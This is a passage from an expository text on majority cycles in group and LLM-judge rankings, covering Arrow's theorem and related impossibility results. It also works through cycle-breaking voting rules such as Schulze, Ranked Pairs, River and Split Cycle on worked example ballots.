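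A count that ignores presentation order can badly overstate cycles. If a judge shown each pair in both orders always chose the first reply, it would seem to prefer each reply to every other, and every triple would look like a cycle. In *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), eight small models compared six chatbot replies at a time, and the average cycle rate for how engaging the replies were was 0.44. If a judge has exactly one verdict on each pair, six options can contain at most 8 cycles among their 20 triples, a rate of 0.40. The reported rate is higher, probably because it includes pairs on which the verdict changed with the order.

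Correcting for order does not always remove cycles. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistencies by 17 to 44 per cent compared with choosing an order at random. Some cycles remained even where all three of its verdicts were the same in both orders. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced its sensitivity to order but produced more cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports more cycles with step-by-step reasoning, although the reasoning made the judges more accurate. A judge with fewer cycles is not necessarily better, since one that ranked by length alone would produce no cycles.

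### One inconsistent judge or several consistent ones

A cycle in one judge's comparisons calls for a different response than a cycle across several judges. In Condorcet's example, each of the three judges has a consistent ranking and would give it again if asked. Their cycle comes from disagreement, so more careful questioning will not remove it. When a single model's comparisons form a cycle, the model may have guessed on close pairs or applied a different criterion to each pair.

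To find out which kind of cycle it has, a panel should check each judge's own comparisons before combining them. A simple formula counts the cycles. If a judge compares every pair of n options, and option i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of three-option cycles is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term counts all triples, and the second counts the consistent ones, since each of these contains exactly one option that beats the other two. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing T by its largest possible value for n options and subtracting the result from one. This gives the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

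The formula also works for majorities. In the example with 42 ballots, A and D each win two comparisons, and B and C each win one. Two of the four triples are cyclic, so T is 2, the maximum for four options. The coefficient is therefore 0, even though reversing only C's victory over D would remove every cycle. With so few options, the coefficient is too crude to show how fragile the cycles are.

The coefficient also doesn't show whether a judge would give the same answers again. A judge who makes up a new random ranking each time never produces a cycle, while another may repeat the same cycle every time. Pokharel and colleagues found a similar difference among three small models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but its rankings were never the most stable from one run to the next. Qwen's rankings were the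 most stable on all four, but it had the most cycles on three of them.

Combining several judges can average out their individual mistakes. Hu and colleagues proved that if there is one true ranking, and each judge independently gets each pair right more often than not, the probability of failing to recover that ranking falls exponentially with the number of judges. Because this result assumes that real preferences contain no cycle, it cannot justify treating every cycle as an error, and a method that deletes cycles would also delete one that reflects real disagreement. Independence is also a strong assumption, since Gupta and Kumar found that different models tended to have trouble with the same articles, so several models may make the same mistake. Repeated answers from a single model are even weaker evidence and should not count as the answers of separate judges.

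### Checking a cycle

The first step is to recount the margins from the original rankings and check how the count treats ties and missing answers. In Minneapolis, 822 voters ranked Gordon but neither of the other two finalists, so they expressed no preference between Arab and Worlobah, whose contest was decided by 19 votes. If more of them had ranked a second finalist, the cycle could easily have disappeared.

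If the judges are language models, or people who see two options side by side, the next step is to repeat every comparison with the order of the two options swapped. Verdicts that change with the order should count as ties. Repeating the comparisons in the original order as well shows how much the verdicts vary for other reasons.

The panel can then resample its judges. With 42 judges, it draws 42 rankings at random from the original 42, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It recounts the majorities and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The share of samples that contain the same cycle shows how much the cycle depends on a few particular judges. Drawing whole rankings is important because changing one ranking affects several margins at once.

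In Barbaro and Kurella's sample of 938 respondents for the Dutch election of 2017, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the greens by only 376 to 368. D66 also beat the greens, so reversing both narrow results would have produced a cycle. But the only strict ranking that counts against both results puts the greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only 50 respondents held it. Other respondents who helped to reverse one result would usually have strengthened the other or left it unchanged. There is therefore little doubt that a Condorcet winner existed, though the narrow margins leave some doubt about which party it was.

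The last check is whether the smallest majority in the cycle would survive resampling. In Minneapolis, this is Worlobah's lead of 19 among the 8,093 voters who expressed a preference between her and Arab. The standard deviation of the margin is about 90, so resampling would reverse her lead roughly two times in five. The whole cycle would survive in a little over 40 per cent of samples, and Arab would be the Condorcet winner in most of the others.

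The 42 ballots have a somewhat stronger cycle, in which D beats A, A beats C and C beats D. Its weakest link is C's 24 to 18 win over D. C would fail to beat D in about 22 per cent of samples, and all three wins would hold in about two thirds. If the 42 judges represent a larger group, this is enough to take the cycle seriously but not to establish that the larger group has one.

### What small panels cannot establish

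Three judges can never provide strong evidence of a cycle in a larger group. In any three-option cycle among them, every majority is two to one, the smallest majority three judges can have. Three judges drawn from an evenly divided population would always produce a majority at least that large, in one direction or the other.

Larger panels are also limited, because at most two thirds of the judges can support the weakest majority in a three-option cycle. With 30 judges, that is a vote of 20 to 10. If the population were evenly divided between two options, a given option would receive 20 or more of the 30 votes just under 5 per cent of the time, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. A panel of fewer than 30 judges cannot produce a three-option cycle in which every majority passes this test.

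A small panel can also miss a cycle. If a large population divides equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each step of the cycle has two-thirds support, and no three-option cycle can be stronger. But three judges chosen at random will hold three different rankings only 22 per cent of the time. Otherwise at least two of them share a ranking, which decides every pair, so the panel's majority order is consistent.

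These limits matter only when the judges represent other people. If the three members of a committee have the sole right to decide and hold Condorcet's three rankings, their cycle is real even though there are only three of them. Asking what a larger group would have thought does not settle which option the committee should choose.

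## What no rule for breaking cycles can guarantee

Any rule that picks a winner from a majority cycle will sometimes behave oddly. Suppose three judges hold Condorcet's rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and their rule picks A. Then B, which A beats, drops out. Two of the three judges prefer C to A, so if the rule follows the majority whenever there are only two options, it must now pick C, although no judge has changed a ranking and B was not the winner.

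The same thing happens if the rule picks B and then C drops out, or picks C and then A drops out. Declaring a three-way tie doesn't help, because A would go from joint winner to loser when B dropped out. So no rule can both follow the majority on every pair and keep its choice whenever a losing option drops out. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem extends the difficulty to rules that do not use majorities.

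### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow asked which rules turn the judges' rankings into a collective ranking in an acceptable way. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, he set five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every profile, so judges may rank the options in any way they like.
- Collective ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
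- Unanimity (also called the weak Pareto condition): if every judge ranks x above y, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how the judges rank x against y.
- No dictator: there is no judge whose strict preferences the result follows in every profile.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting fails only collective ordering, and Borda's method fails only independence. In the encyclopedia's example, three judges rank four options ABCD, BACD and BACD. Borda's method gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, so B beats A by 8 points to 7. If judge 1 moves B to the bottom, B falls to 6 points and A wins, although every judge still ranks A and B in the same order.

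Independence differs from the requirement that a winner should still win if another option is removed, though the two are easy to confuse. The Borda example concerns independence, because a judge's opinion of B relative to C and D changes while all the options stay. The opening example concerns the other requirement, since an option is removed and the judges' opinions stay the same. Arrow argued for independence using the case of a candidate who dies after the vote, and scholars still disagree about whether he confused the two requirements.

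### A proof that starts from Condorcet's paradox

Most proofs of Arrow's theorem show that a rule with the first four properties must have a dictator. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, instead finds, for every rule without a dictator, a profile for which the rule gives contradictory results. The proof below follows his steps.

Each judge ranks three options, A, B and C, without ties and answers three questions: is A above B, is B above C, and is C above A? Three yeses would be a cycle, and three noes would be the reverse cycle. The other six combinations correspond to the six possible rankings, so every judge gives at least one yes and at least one no. The collective answers must also include at least one of each. Independence means that the rule settles each question using only the judges' answers to that question, and unanimity means that it accepts any answer they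 all give.

Declaring a tie does not avoid the problem. Suppose the rule ties A and B when a group G prefers A and everyone else prefers B. If G ranks ABC and the others rank BCA, all judges put B above C, so the result must put B above C, and also A, since A is tied with B. If G ranks ACB and the others rank CBA, all judges put C above B, so the result must put C above both B and A. But in both profiles G prefers A to C and the others prefer C to A, so these opposite orders of A and C violate independence.

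**The same groups win on every question.** A group wins on a question if the collective answer is yes when its members say yes and everyone else says no. Let G say yes to "A above B" and no to "B above C", while the others say the opposite. Every judge has given one yes and one no, so they can all give the same answer to "C above A", whether yes or no. If they all say yes, the other two collective answers cannot both be yes. If they all say no, the other two cannot both be no. So G wins on "A above B" exactly when the others do not win on "B above C". The same argument, with a unanimous answer to "A above B" instead, shows that G wins on "C above A" exactly when the others do not win on "B above C". G therefore wins on both "A above B" and "C above A" or on neither, and by symmetry a group that wins on one question wins on all three. It follows that if we divide the panel into any two groups,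 exactly one of them is a winning group.

**The smallest winning group has one member.** The whole panel is a winning group, so there must be a winning group with no smaller winning group inside it. Suppose it has at least two members. Split it into two parts, P and Q, and call the rest of the panel R. Since P is not a winning group, Q and R together are one. Since Q is not a winning group, P and R together are one. Now give the judges these rankings:

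| | A above B? | B above C? | C above A? | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | yes | no | yes | CAB |
| **Q** | yes | yes | no | ABC |
| **R** | no | yes | yes | BCA |
| **Winning group** | P and Q | Q and R | P and R | |

All three collective answers are yes, so they form a cycle. The rankings are Condorcet's, with three groups in place of his three judges. A rule that never produces a cycle must therefore have a winning group with only one member.

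**That member is a dictator.** Call this judge d, and suppose some group T without d also wins. Let d rank CAB, T's members rank BCA, and everyone else rank CBA. The result puts A above B because d wins, B above C because T wins, and C above A because everyone agrees. This is another cycle, so no group without d can win. Every group that includes d therefore wins, and the result always follows d's ranking.

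With more options, the same argument applies to any three of them. Sets of three that share a pair must have the same dictator, so one judge dictates the whole ranking.

With three judges, it is possible to check every rule by hand. Once the same groups win on every question, the only thing left to decide is which judges can prevail alone against the other two. That leaves eight rules:

| Judges who prevail alone | Number of rules | What the rule does | Rankings of judges 1, 2 and 3 that give a cycle |
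|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Follows the majority | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| One | 3 | Always follows that judge | None |
| Two, such as 1 and 2 | 3 | Opposes judge 3 unless all agree | BCA, CAB, CBA |
| All three | 1 | Follows the minority unless all agree | ABC, BCA, CAB |

Only the three dictatorships never produce a cycle. D'Antoni calculates that the same conditions leave 128 rules for four judges and more than two billion for six, so larger panels need the general proof.

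### Allowing ties to be inconsistent

A collective ordering cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences, nor can it rank A above B while tying B with C and C with A. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends D'Antoni's proof to rankings with ties and counts the second kind of result as a cycle too, because at least one of its steps is strict. It also proves that any rule that meets Arrow's other four conditions produces, for some profile, a cycle through all the options with at least one strict step.

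This is why Schwartz objects to reading Arrow's theorem as a result about cycles. A ban on cycles of strict victories is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, and the contradiction appears only because Arrow required more than the absence of such cycles. So a panel might accept inconsistent ties and require only that strict preferences be transitive, meaning that if the result puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C.

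This gains little, because every rule that meets the weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions is an oligarchy, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969. In an oligarchy, a group of judges decides the order of two options whenever all its members prefer the same one. Each member also has a veto, so the result never puts x above y if that member prefers y. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

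The oligarchy arises because the overlap of any two decisive groups is also decisive. A group is decisive if the result ranks one option above another whenever all its members do, whatever the other judges think. Suppose that G and H are both decisive. Let the judges who belong to both rank ABC, those only in G rank CAB, those only in H rank BCA, and everyone else CBA. All of G put A above B, and all of H put B above C, so the result must put A above C. Only the judges in both groups prefer A to C, so they have prevailed over everyone else on this pair. An argument like the one in Arrow's proof extends their power to every pair. If we keep taking overlaps, we reach a smallest decisive group, which is contained in all the others. No group is decisive unless it includes every member of this smallest group, so each of those members has a veto.

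A panel can avoid favoring any judge by making every judge an oligarch, but then one option ranks above another only if all the judges agree. With the 42 ballots from the earlier example, the largest majority is 27, so all four options would tie. A smaller oligarchy could settle more pairs, but it would ignore the other judges wherever its members agree.

### Vetoes and supermajorities

The panel could ask for even less, requiring only that strict victories never form a cycle. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that some judge still has a veto if there are at least four judges and at least three options, and the rule is positively responsive and meets Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence. A rule is positively responsive if, whenever x is tied with y or ahead of it, a single judge's move in favour of x leaves x strictly ahead.

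Schwartz calls positive responsiveness "innocent looking but almost always false". A committee that requires a supermajority violates it, because one more vote may not reach the threshold. Such committees can avoid both cycles and vetoes if they have few enough options.

Suppose a panel of nine judges puts x above y only if at least seven of them prefer x. At most two judges then reject each step of a cycle. Each judge must reject at least one step, so a cycle needs at least nine rejections. A cycle of four options is impossible because its four steps allow at most eight. With five options, up to ten rejections are allowed and a cycle can occur. For example, let two judges hold each of the rankings ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB and DEABC, and let the ninth hold EABCD. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and E beats A by seven votes to two, and D beats E by eight to one.

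The number of options at which cycles become possible is the Nakamura number of a voting rule, after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura. In general, it is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. If q of n judges must agree, with q more than half but fewer than all of them, it equals n/(n − q), rounded up. Nine judges therefore have these possibilities:

| Votes needed | Largest number of options that can never form a cycle |
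|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 9 | Any number |

Raising the threshold leaves more questions undecided. Under the threshold of seven, a 6 to 3 majority does not decide a question, and if the current policy stays in place when a question is undecided, any three of the nine judges can keep it. For 42 judges and four options, a threshold that excludes cycles in every profile must be at least 32 votes. No majority in the example is close to that, so every option would remain unbeaten. A threshold of 25 would remove the cycles from these ballots by cancelling C's 24 to 18 win over D, but B and D would both be unbeaten, and other ballots could still produce a cycle at that threshold.

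### Strategic rankings

So far the judges have reported their rankings honestly. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule always picks a single winner and at least three options can win, then either one judge's favourite always wins or some judge can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

Under Condorcet methods, a majority cycle is enough to let a judge gain by misreporting a ranking. Suppose such a rule picks A when three judges hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Judge 2, who ranks A last, can report CBA instead of BCA. C then beats both A and B by two votes to one, so the rule must pick C, which judge 2 prefers to A. If the rule had picked B or C, the judge who ranks that option last could have gained in the same way.

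In a larger panel, changing the winner usually takes more than one judge. Suppose a Condorcet method picks D from the 42 ballots, and thirteen judges rank D last. If all thirteen moved C to the top of their rankings, C would beat A and B by 8 votes each and D by 6, so the method would have to pick C. The thirteen would need to know roughly how the other judges were going to vote, and each would have to trust the other twelve to go along.

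The Borda example from earlier in this section also shows strategic ranking. Judge 1, whose true ranking is ABCD, can make A win by moving B from second place to last. When critics objected that judges could do this, Borda is said to have replied that his method was intended for honest people. The political scientist Iain McLean treats such manipulation as a reason to insist on independence. However, a rule that decides every pair by majority meets independence, and judge 2 could still manipulate the choice once the majorities formed a cycle.

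John Duggan and Schwartz proved a version of the theorem that also covers rules that can return several winners, as a rule might when a cycle leaves the options in perfectly symmetrical positions. Schwartz considers this version more relevant because real rules can produce ties.

### When a judge does better by staying away

A judge may also get a better result by staying away than by submitting an honest ranking. A rule satisfies participation if this can never happen. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet method that always picks a single winner satisfies participation when there are at least four options and at least 25 judges. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams had earlier found the same failure, which they called the no-show paradox, in the elimination rule that Minneapolis uses.

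The 42 ballots can illustrate it with maximin, a Condorcet method that picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. B wins, because its worst defeat is by 4 votes, against 6 for D, 10 for C and 12 for A. Now three more judges arrive, all with the ranking ABDC. They change the margins as follows:

| Option | Worst defeat with 42 judges | Worst defeat with 45 judges |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12, to D | 9, to D |
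| B | 4, to D | 5, to A |
| C | 10, to A | 13, to A |
| D | 6, to C | 3, to C |

D now wins, although all three newcomers prefer B to D and B would have won without them. They enlarged B's defeat by A when they ranked A above B, and they reduced D's only defeat when they ranked D above C.

Moulin's theorem left open how many judges make the paradox unavoidable. To study this question, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. There were too many profiles to examine, because four options can be ranked in 24 ways and each additional judge multiplies the number of profiles by 24. They therefore looked for a rule that depends only on the margins, which have far fewer combinations.

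For four options and up to eleven judges, the program found a Condorcet method that satisfies participation. For twelve judges, it found a contradiction, which Brandt and his co-authors turned into a hand-checkable proof that no single-winner Condorcet method satisfies participation in that case. The method for eleven judges chooses a maximin winner in 99.8 per cent of cases. But a panel that always chooses a maximin winner can satisfy participation only with six judges or fewer. For Kemeny's rule, which looks for the ranking that agrees most with the judges, the limit is three.

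A small committee could therefore avoid the paradox, but only by adopting an unfamiliar rule that a computer constructed. A larger one must choose between participation and always electing the Condorcet winner. Borda's method satisfies participation, provided ties are broken in a fixed order, because a new ballot never gives an option fewer points than one that the ballot ranks lower. But it sometimes rejects the Condorcet winner.

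### Criteria in place of judges

Arrow's proof uses only rankings, so one could replace the judges with criteria. The dictator would then be a criterion that decides the order of any two options it doesn't rank equally. If Arrow's conditions are still reasonable for criteria, a single person with three or more criteria faces the same impossibility as a committee.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that Arrow's conditions are reasonable for scientists who choose between theories. A theory that is better on every criterion should rank higher (unanimity), and the comparison of two theories should not depend on how a third scores (independence). There also seems to be no reason to rule out in advance any of the ways the criteria might rank the theories. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn had claimed that criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope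 can be combined in many equally rational ways. Okasha points out that Arrow's theorem implies something much worse, that no acceptable way exists.

The condition against dictators is less compelling for criteria than for judges. It is unfair for one judge to overrule all the others, but a person may sensibly put one criterion first and use the rest only to break ties. An empiricist might rank theories this way, with fit to the data first. Okasha replies that data contain random errors, so a theory that fits them slightly better can be worse, and giving fit absolute priority would reward theories for reproducing the errors. The same problem affects any criterion that the panel measures imprecisely, because under absolute priority even a tiny measured difference is decisive.

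The philosopher Susan Hurley had already rejected the comparison with voters in the 1980s. A voter could have ranked the options differently, but a moral criterion such as justice can rank given options in only one way. Michael Morreau makes a similar objection to Okasha. A theory that is simpler than another could not have been more complicated than it and still have been the same theory. A rule does not need to handle rankings that could never occur, so Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain does not apply.

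Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts much of this but replies that it does not remove the threat, because the impossibility can arise even when some profiles are excluded. Suppose simplicity always ranks three theories ABC, while accuracy can rank them in any way. A rule that puts A first and lets accuracy decide between B and C always produces a ranking, respects unanimity and independence, and makes neither criterion a dictator, so it meets all of Arrow's remaining conditions. But it is hard to see why accuracy should matter for B and C and never for A. Okasha reports a proof by the economist John Weymark that this defect is unavoidable with two such criteria and no ties, since a single criterion always decides at least one pair among any three theories. So even if Morreau is right that the theorem does not apply, there may be no rule that anyone would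 want to use.

Whether the objection applies also depends on what the rule is for. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, defends unrestricted domain on practical grounds. Even if simplicity can rank a particular set of theories in only one way, scientists want a rule they can reuse for other theories. This seems right for a panel that evaluates new research proposals every year or new chatbot answers every minute, because it cannot know in advance how its criteria will rank them.

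A different set of theorems avoids the dispute by using only one profile. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, replaced independence with a condition called single-profile neutrality. Under this condition, if the criteria rank x against y in the same pattern as they rank z against w, the result must treat both pairs alike. Suppose honesty ranks three answers XYZ and helpfulness ranks them ZXY. Both criteria put X above Y. Honesty puts X and Y above Z, and helpfulness puts them both below Z, so neutrality requires the same verdict on X against Z as on Y against Z. If both were ties, X and Y would also have to be tied, which contradicts the unanimous ranking of X above Y. The result must therefore follow honesty on both pairs or helpfulness on both, so one criterion determines the entire result.

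This leaves neutrality as the condition to question. X may be far more honest than Z and only slightly less helpful, while Y is barely more honest than Z and much less helpful. X and Y each rank above Z on honesty and below it on helpfulness, but the sizes of the differences are a good reason to put X above Z and Z above Y. Using these sizes requires more information than rankings contain, such as grades or scores that can be compared across criteria. The economist Aanund Hylland also questioned the ban on dictators in this setting. In a single profile, a "dictator" may just have been on the winning side every time, which can happen under a fair procedure.

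### Riker and his critics

In 1982 the political scientist William Riker argued from these theorems that democracy cannot be government by the will of the people, because there is no coherent popular will for an election to reveal. Different rules can produce different winners from the same votes, and people can manipulate the rules. The 42 ballots give his argument some support. B wins under maximin, while D wins if the judges count only first choices, and nothing in the ballots makes either rule the true measure of what the panel wants.

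Riker's critics reply that he relied on conditions that a democracy need not meet. Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, argued in 2003 that the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" encourages people to confuse candidates who are not on the ballot with candidates who are. In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Arrow's condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Those opinions were as easy to observe as any others, and they might reveal something about how voters saw Bush and Gore.

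Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, add that a majority for A over B may be enough to rank A above B in one election but not in another where B beats C and C beats A. They propose a weaker form of independence that allows for this. However, anyone proposing a rule that violates independence still has to justify how it uses the additional information, and the theorems on strategic ranking and participation still apply.

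A more serious problem for Riker is that almost all the elections researchers have checked had an option that beat every other by majority. Arrow's theorem shows that a rule must fail for some profile, not that it fails for most. When one option beats every other, the absence of a rule that works in all cases is a weak reason to doubt that the voters preferred it. Riker's argument is much stronger when there is a real cycle, since the choice of rule can then determine the winner even if every voter is honest.

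## Breaking a cycle by the size of the majorities

When a cycle is real and the group must still choose, the usual remedy is to set aside the narrowest majority in it. In the Minneapolis cycle, that is Worlobah's 19-vote victory over Arab. Without it, the order is Arab, Gordon, Worlobah, so Arab would have won the seat instead of Worlobah.

Breaking a cycle means overruling at least one majority, and this method overrules the one with the smallest lead. A few mistaken or missing ballots could have reversed that majority most easily. Holliday and colleagues trace the idea back to Condorcet.

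With three options and no equal margins, the idea leads to only one winner, the option whose single loss is the narrowest. With four or more, cycles can overlap, so setting aside a victory in one cycle may also break another. The 42 ballots from the earlier example contain three overlapping cycles. Their six victories, from largest to smallest, are D over A (12), A over C (10), B over C (8), C over D (6), D over B (4) and A over B (2).

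Six rules apply the idea to these numbers in different ways. Two pick B, three pick D, and one keeps both.

### Minimax and Schulze's rule

Minimax, which appeared in the previous section as maximin, picks B, the option whose worst loss is smallest. Because the rule considers only each option's worst loss, it can pick a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option. None of the other five rules ever does this. Suppose 14 judges hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so that A, B and C each lose once by 14 votes. If 20 of these judges put a new option Z first and the other 22 put it last, Z loses to each of the others by 22 to 20. Minimax still picks Z, because its worst loss is only 2 votes.

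Schulze's rule, also known as Beat Path, compares chains of victories. A path from x to y is a chain that starts at x and ends at y, in which each option beats the next. The strength of a path is the smallest margin of victory in it. The rule ranks x above y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x.

Take B and D. B loses to D directly, but B beats C by 8 and C beats D by 6, which gives a path of strength 6. In the other direction, D beats B by 4, and the detour through A has a strength of only 2. B therefore ranks above D, by 6 to 4. The table gives the strength of the strongest path from the option on the left to the option at the top, with the path in brackets:

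| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 4 (A, C, D, B) | 10 (A, C) | 6 (A, C, D) |
| **B** | 6 (B, C, D, A) | – | 8 (B, C) | 6 (B, C, D) |
| **C** | 6 (C, D, A) | 4 (C, D, B) | – | 6 (C, D) |
| **D** | 12 (D, A) | 4 (D, B) | 10 (D, A, C) | – |

B has the stronger path against A (6 to 4), C (8 to 4) and D (6 to 4), so B wins. D is ahead of A and C, and A is ahead of C, so the full ranking is B, D, A, C. The rule can handle long lists, since the number of steps in the algorithm from *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) grows with the cube of the number of options. An AI system for mediating group discussions uses the rule.

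The result puts B above D, although 23 of the 42 judges prefer D to B. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) object to this use of indirect paths in *Split Cycle*. They think x should eliminate y only if a majority prefers x to y, and they find it hard to see how to explain any other elimination to y's supporters.

### Ranked Pairs and River

The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed Ranked Pairs in 1987. The method builds a ranking by going through the victories from largest to smallest and keeping each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept.

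River follows the same procedure with one more restriction: it keeps at most one loss for each option. Jobst Heitzig described it on a mailing list in 2004, and Döring, Brill and Heitzig, in *The River Voting Method*, give the first full analysis. On the 42 ballots the two rules work as follows:

| Victory | Ranked Pairs | River |
|---|---|---|
| D beats A by 12 | Keep | Keep |
| A beats C by 10 | Keep | Keep |
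| B beats C by 8 | Keep | Discard, because C already has a loss |
| C beats D by 6 | Discard, because D beats A and A beats C | Discard, for the same reason |
| D beats B by 4 | Keep | Keep |
| A beats B by 2 | Keep | Discard, because B already has a loss |

Both rules pick D, the only option with no loss among the victories they keep. Ranked Pairs discards only C's victory over D, which all three cycles share, and the other five victories give the ranking D, A, B, C. River keeps only three victories, D over A, A over C, and D over B, which form a tree with D at the root.

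### Split Cycle

Ranked Pairs can keep D's victory over B because it has already broken that cycle at another point. Split Cycle, the rule of Holliday and Pacuit, instead examines every cycle separately and discards the narrowest victory in each:

| Cycle | Victory to discard |
|---|---|
| D beats A (12), A beats C (10), C beats D (6) | C over D |
| D beats B (4), B beats C (8), C beats D (6) | D over B |
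| D beats A (12), A beats B (2), B beats C (8), C beats D (6) | A over B |

The remaining victories count as defeats: D defeats A, A defeats C, and B defeats C. Nothing defeats B or D, so both are winners. At least one option is always undefeated. If every option were defeated, one could trace the defeats backwards until an option came up twice. Those defeats would form a cycle, which is impossible because Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory in every cycle.

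Döring and her co-authors describe the same winners as the options for which every complaint has an answer. If a majority prefers y to x, the answer is a path from x back to y that is at least as strong as y's victory. D loses to C by 6, but it has a path to C through A with a strength of 10. B loses to D by 4 and to A by 2, but it has paths of strength 6 to both. A fails because it loses to D by 12 and its best path to D has a strength of only 6. C fails because it loses to A by 10 and its best path to A also has a strength of only 6.

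Schulze's rule, Ranked Pairs and River always choose from the options that are undefeated under Split Cycle, so a panel can use any of them to break a tie among those options. Minimax can choose an option that Split Cycle would eliminate, such as Z in the earlier example.

Ties like the one between B and D are uncommon in large groups. In Holliday and Pacuit's simulations with random rankings and very many judges, Split Cycle left an average of 1.01 winners with four options, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty. With four options, 17.5 per cent of such profiles have no Condorcet winner, so fewer than one in ten of the profiles without one can have ended in a tie.

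### Stable Voting and a counterexample with seven options

Holliday and Pacuit also proposed a rule that seems to have nothing to do with cycles. Simple Stable Voting goes through the pairs of options from the largest margin down. For each pair, it asks whether the first option would win if the second were absent, and the first option that passes this test wins. To find the winner among four options, one therefore needs the winners among three, where the option with the smallest loss wins:

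| Pair | Option removed | Winner of the other three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over A (12) | A | B | D fails |
| A over C (10) | C | D | A fails |
| B over C (8) | C | D | B fails |
| C over D (6) | D | A | C fails |
| D over B (4) | B | D | D wins |

The full version, Stable Voting, considers a pair only if its first option is undefeated under Split Cycle. It also picks D here. A public voting website announces the Split Cycle winners first, then uses Stable Voting as the tiebreaker. Holliday and Pacuit conjectured that the simple version's winner is always undefeated under Split Cycle when no two margins are equal, which would make the restriction unnecessary in those cases. Years of computer searches found no exception.

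In 2026 Holliday and colleagues proved the conjecture for up to six options and refuted it for seven or more. They gave an ordinary proof for up to five options. For six and seven, they turned the question into a list of logical conditions and used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether such conditions can all hold at once. For six options, the solver showed in half a second that no counterexample exists. Seven options allow about 21 sextillion essentially different orders of the margins, too many to check one by one, but the solver found a counterexample in 73 seconds. In it, Simple Stable Voting picks an option that another one defeats, while Split Cycle leaves three other options undefeated. With eight options, the solver found a more serious case, in which Split Cycle has a single winner and that option defeats the one that Simple Stable Voting picks.

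The two versions are therefore interchangeable when there are at most six options and no equal margins. The panel can explain the simple version to its members and run the full one, which is usually faster on a computer. With more options, the panel has to choose between them.

### How a losing option can change the winner

Under each of the six rules, the result changes when an option other than the winner drops out. Without A, the remaining options form a cycle in which B has the smallest loss. Without C, D beats both A and B.

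| Rule | All four options | Without A | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | B | B | D |
| Schulze | B | B | D |
| Ranked Pairs | D | B | D |
| River | D | B | D |
| Simple Stable Voting | D | B | D |
| Split Cycle | B and D | B | D |

Under Ranked Pairs and River, D wins instead of B only because the options include A, which 27 of the 42 judges rank below D. Under Minimax and Schulze's rule, B wins only because the options include C, which 25 judges rank below B.

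Condorcet's three rankings show that no rule that follows the majority between two options can avoid every change of this kind. Holliday and Pacuit argue that some of the changes are reasonable. A beats B by 22 to 20, so A's presence is a reason to doubt B, even if A does not win. C's presence is likewise a reason to doubt D, because C beats D. They object only when the option that joins loses to the option it displaces. Suppose x would win without y, and a majority prefers x to y. They call y a spoiler if neither x nor y wins once y joins, and a stealer if y wins.

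In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, the Republican was a spoiler, because the Democrat would have won if the Republican had not run. In a simplified version with 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, then the Democrat, then the Progressive; 29 rank the Democrat first, then the Progressive, then the Republican; and 34 rank the Progressive first, then the Democrat, then the Republican. The Democrat beats the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37. But the city used the same kind of elimination rule as Minneapolis, so the Democrat was eliminated first, with only 29 first choices, and the Progressive won.

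On the 42 ballots, none of the six rules produces a spoiler, but B is a stealer under Minimax and Schulze's rule. Under both rules, D wins the cycle of A, C and D without B, but B wins when it is included, even though a majority prefers D to B.

Other profiles produce spoilers. Holliday and Pacuit construct one for Schulze's rule with five options, V, W, X, Y and Z. Without Y, X wins and Z loses to every other option. When Y joins, X beats it by the largest margin in the profile, but the winner changes from X to Z. They found a similar profile for Ranked Pairs. Minimax is immune to spoilers but not to stealers. Of the six rules, only Split Cycle is immune to both.

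Immunity to both has a price, which is that there may be more than one winner. Suppose the six victories in the example had these sizes instead:

- A beats C by 14
- D beats B by 12
- B beats C by 8
- C beats D by 6
- A beats B by 4
- D beats A by 2

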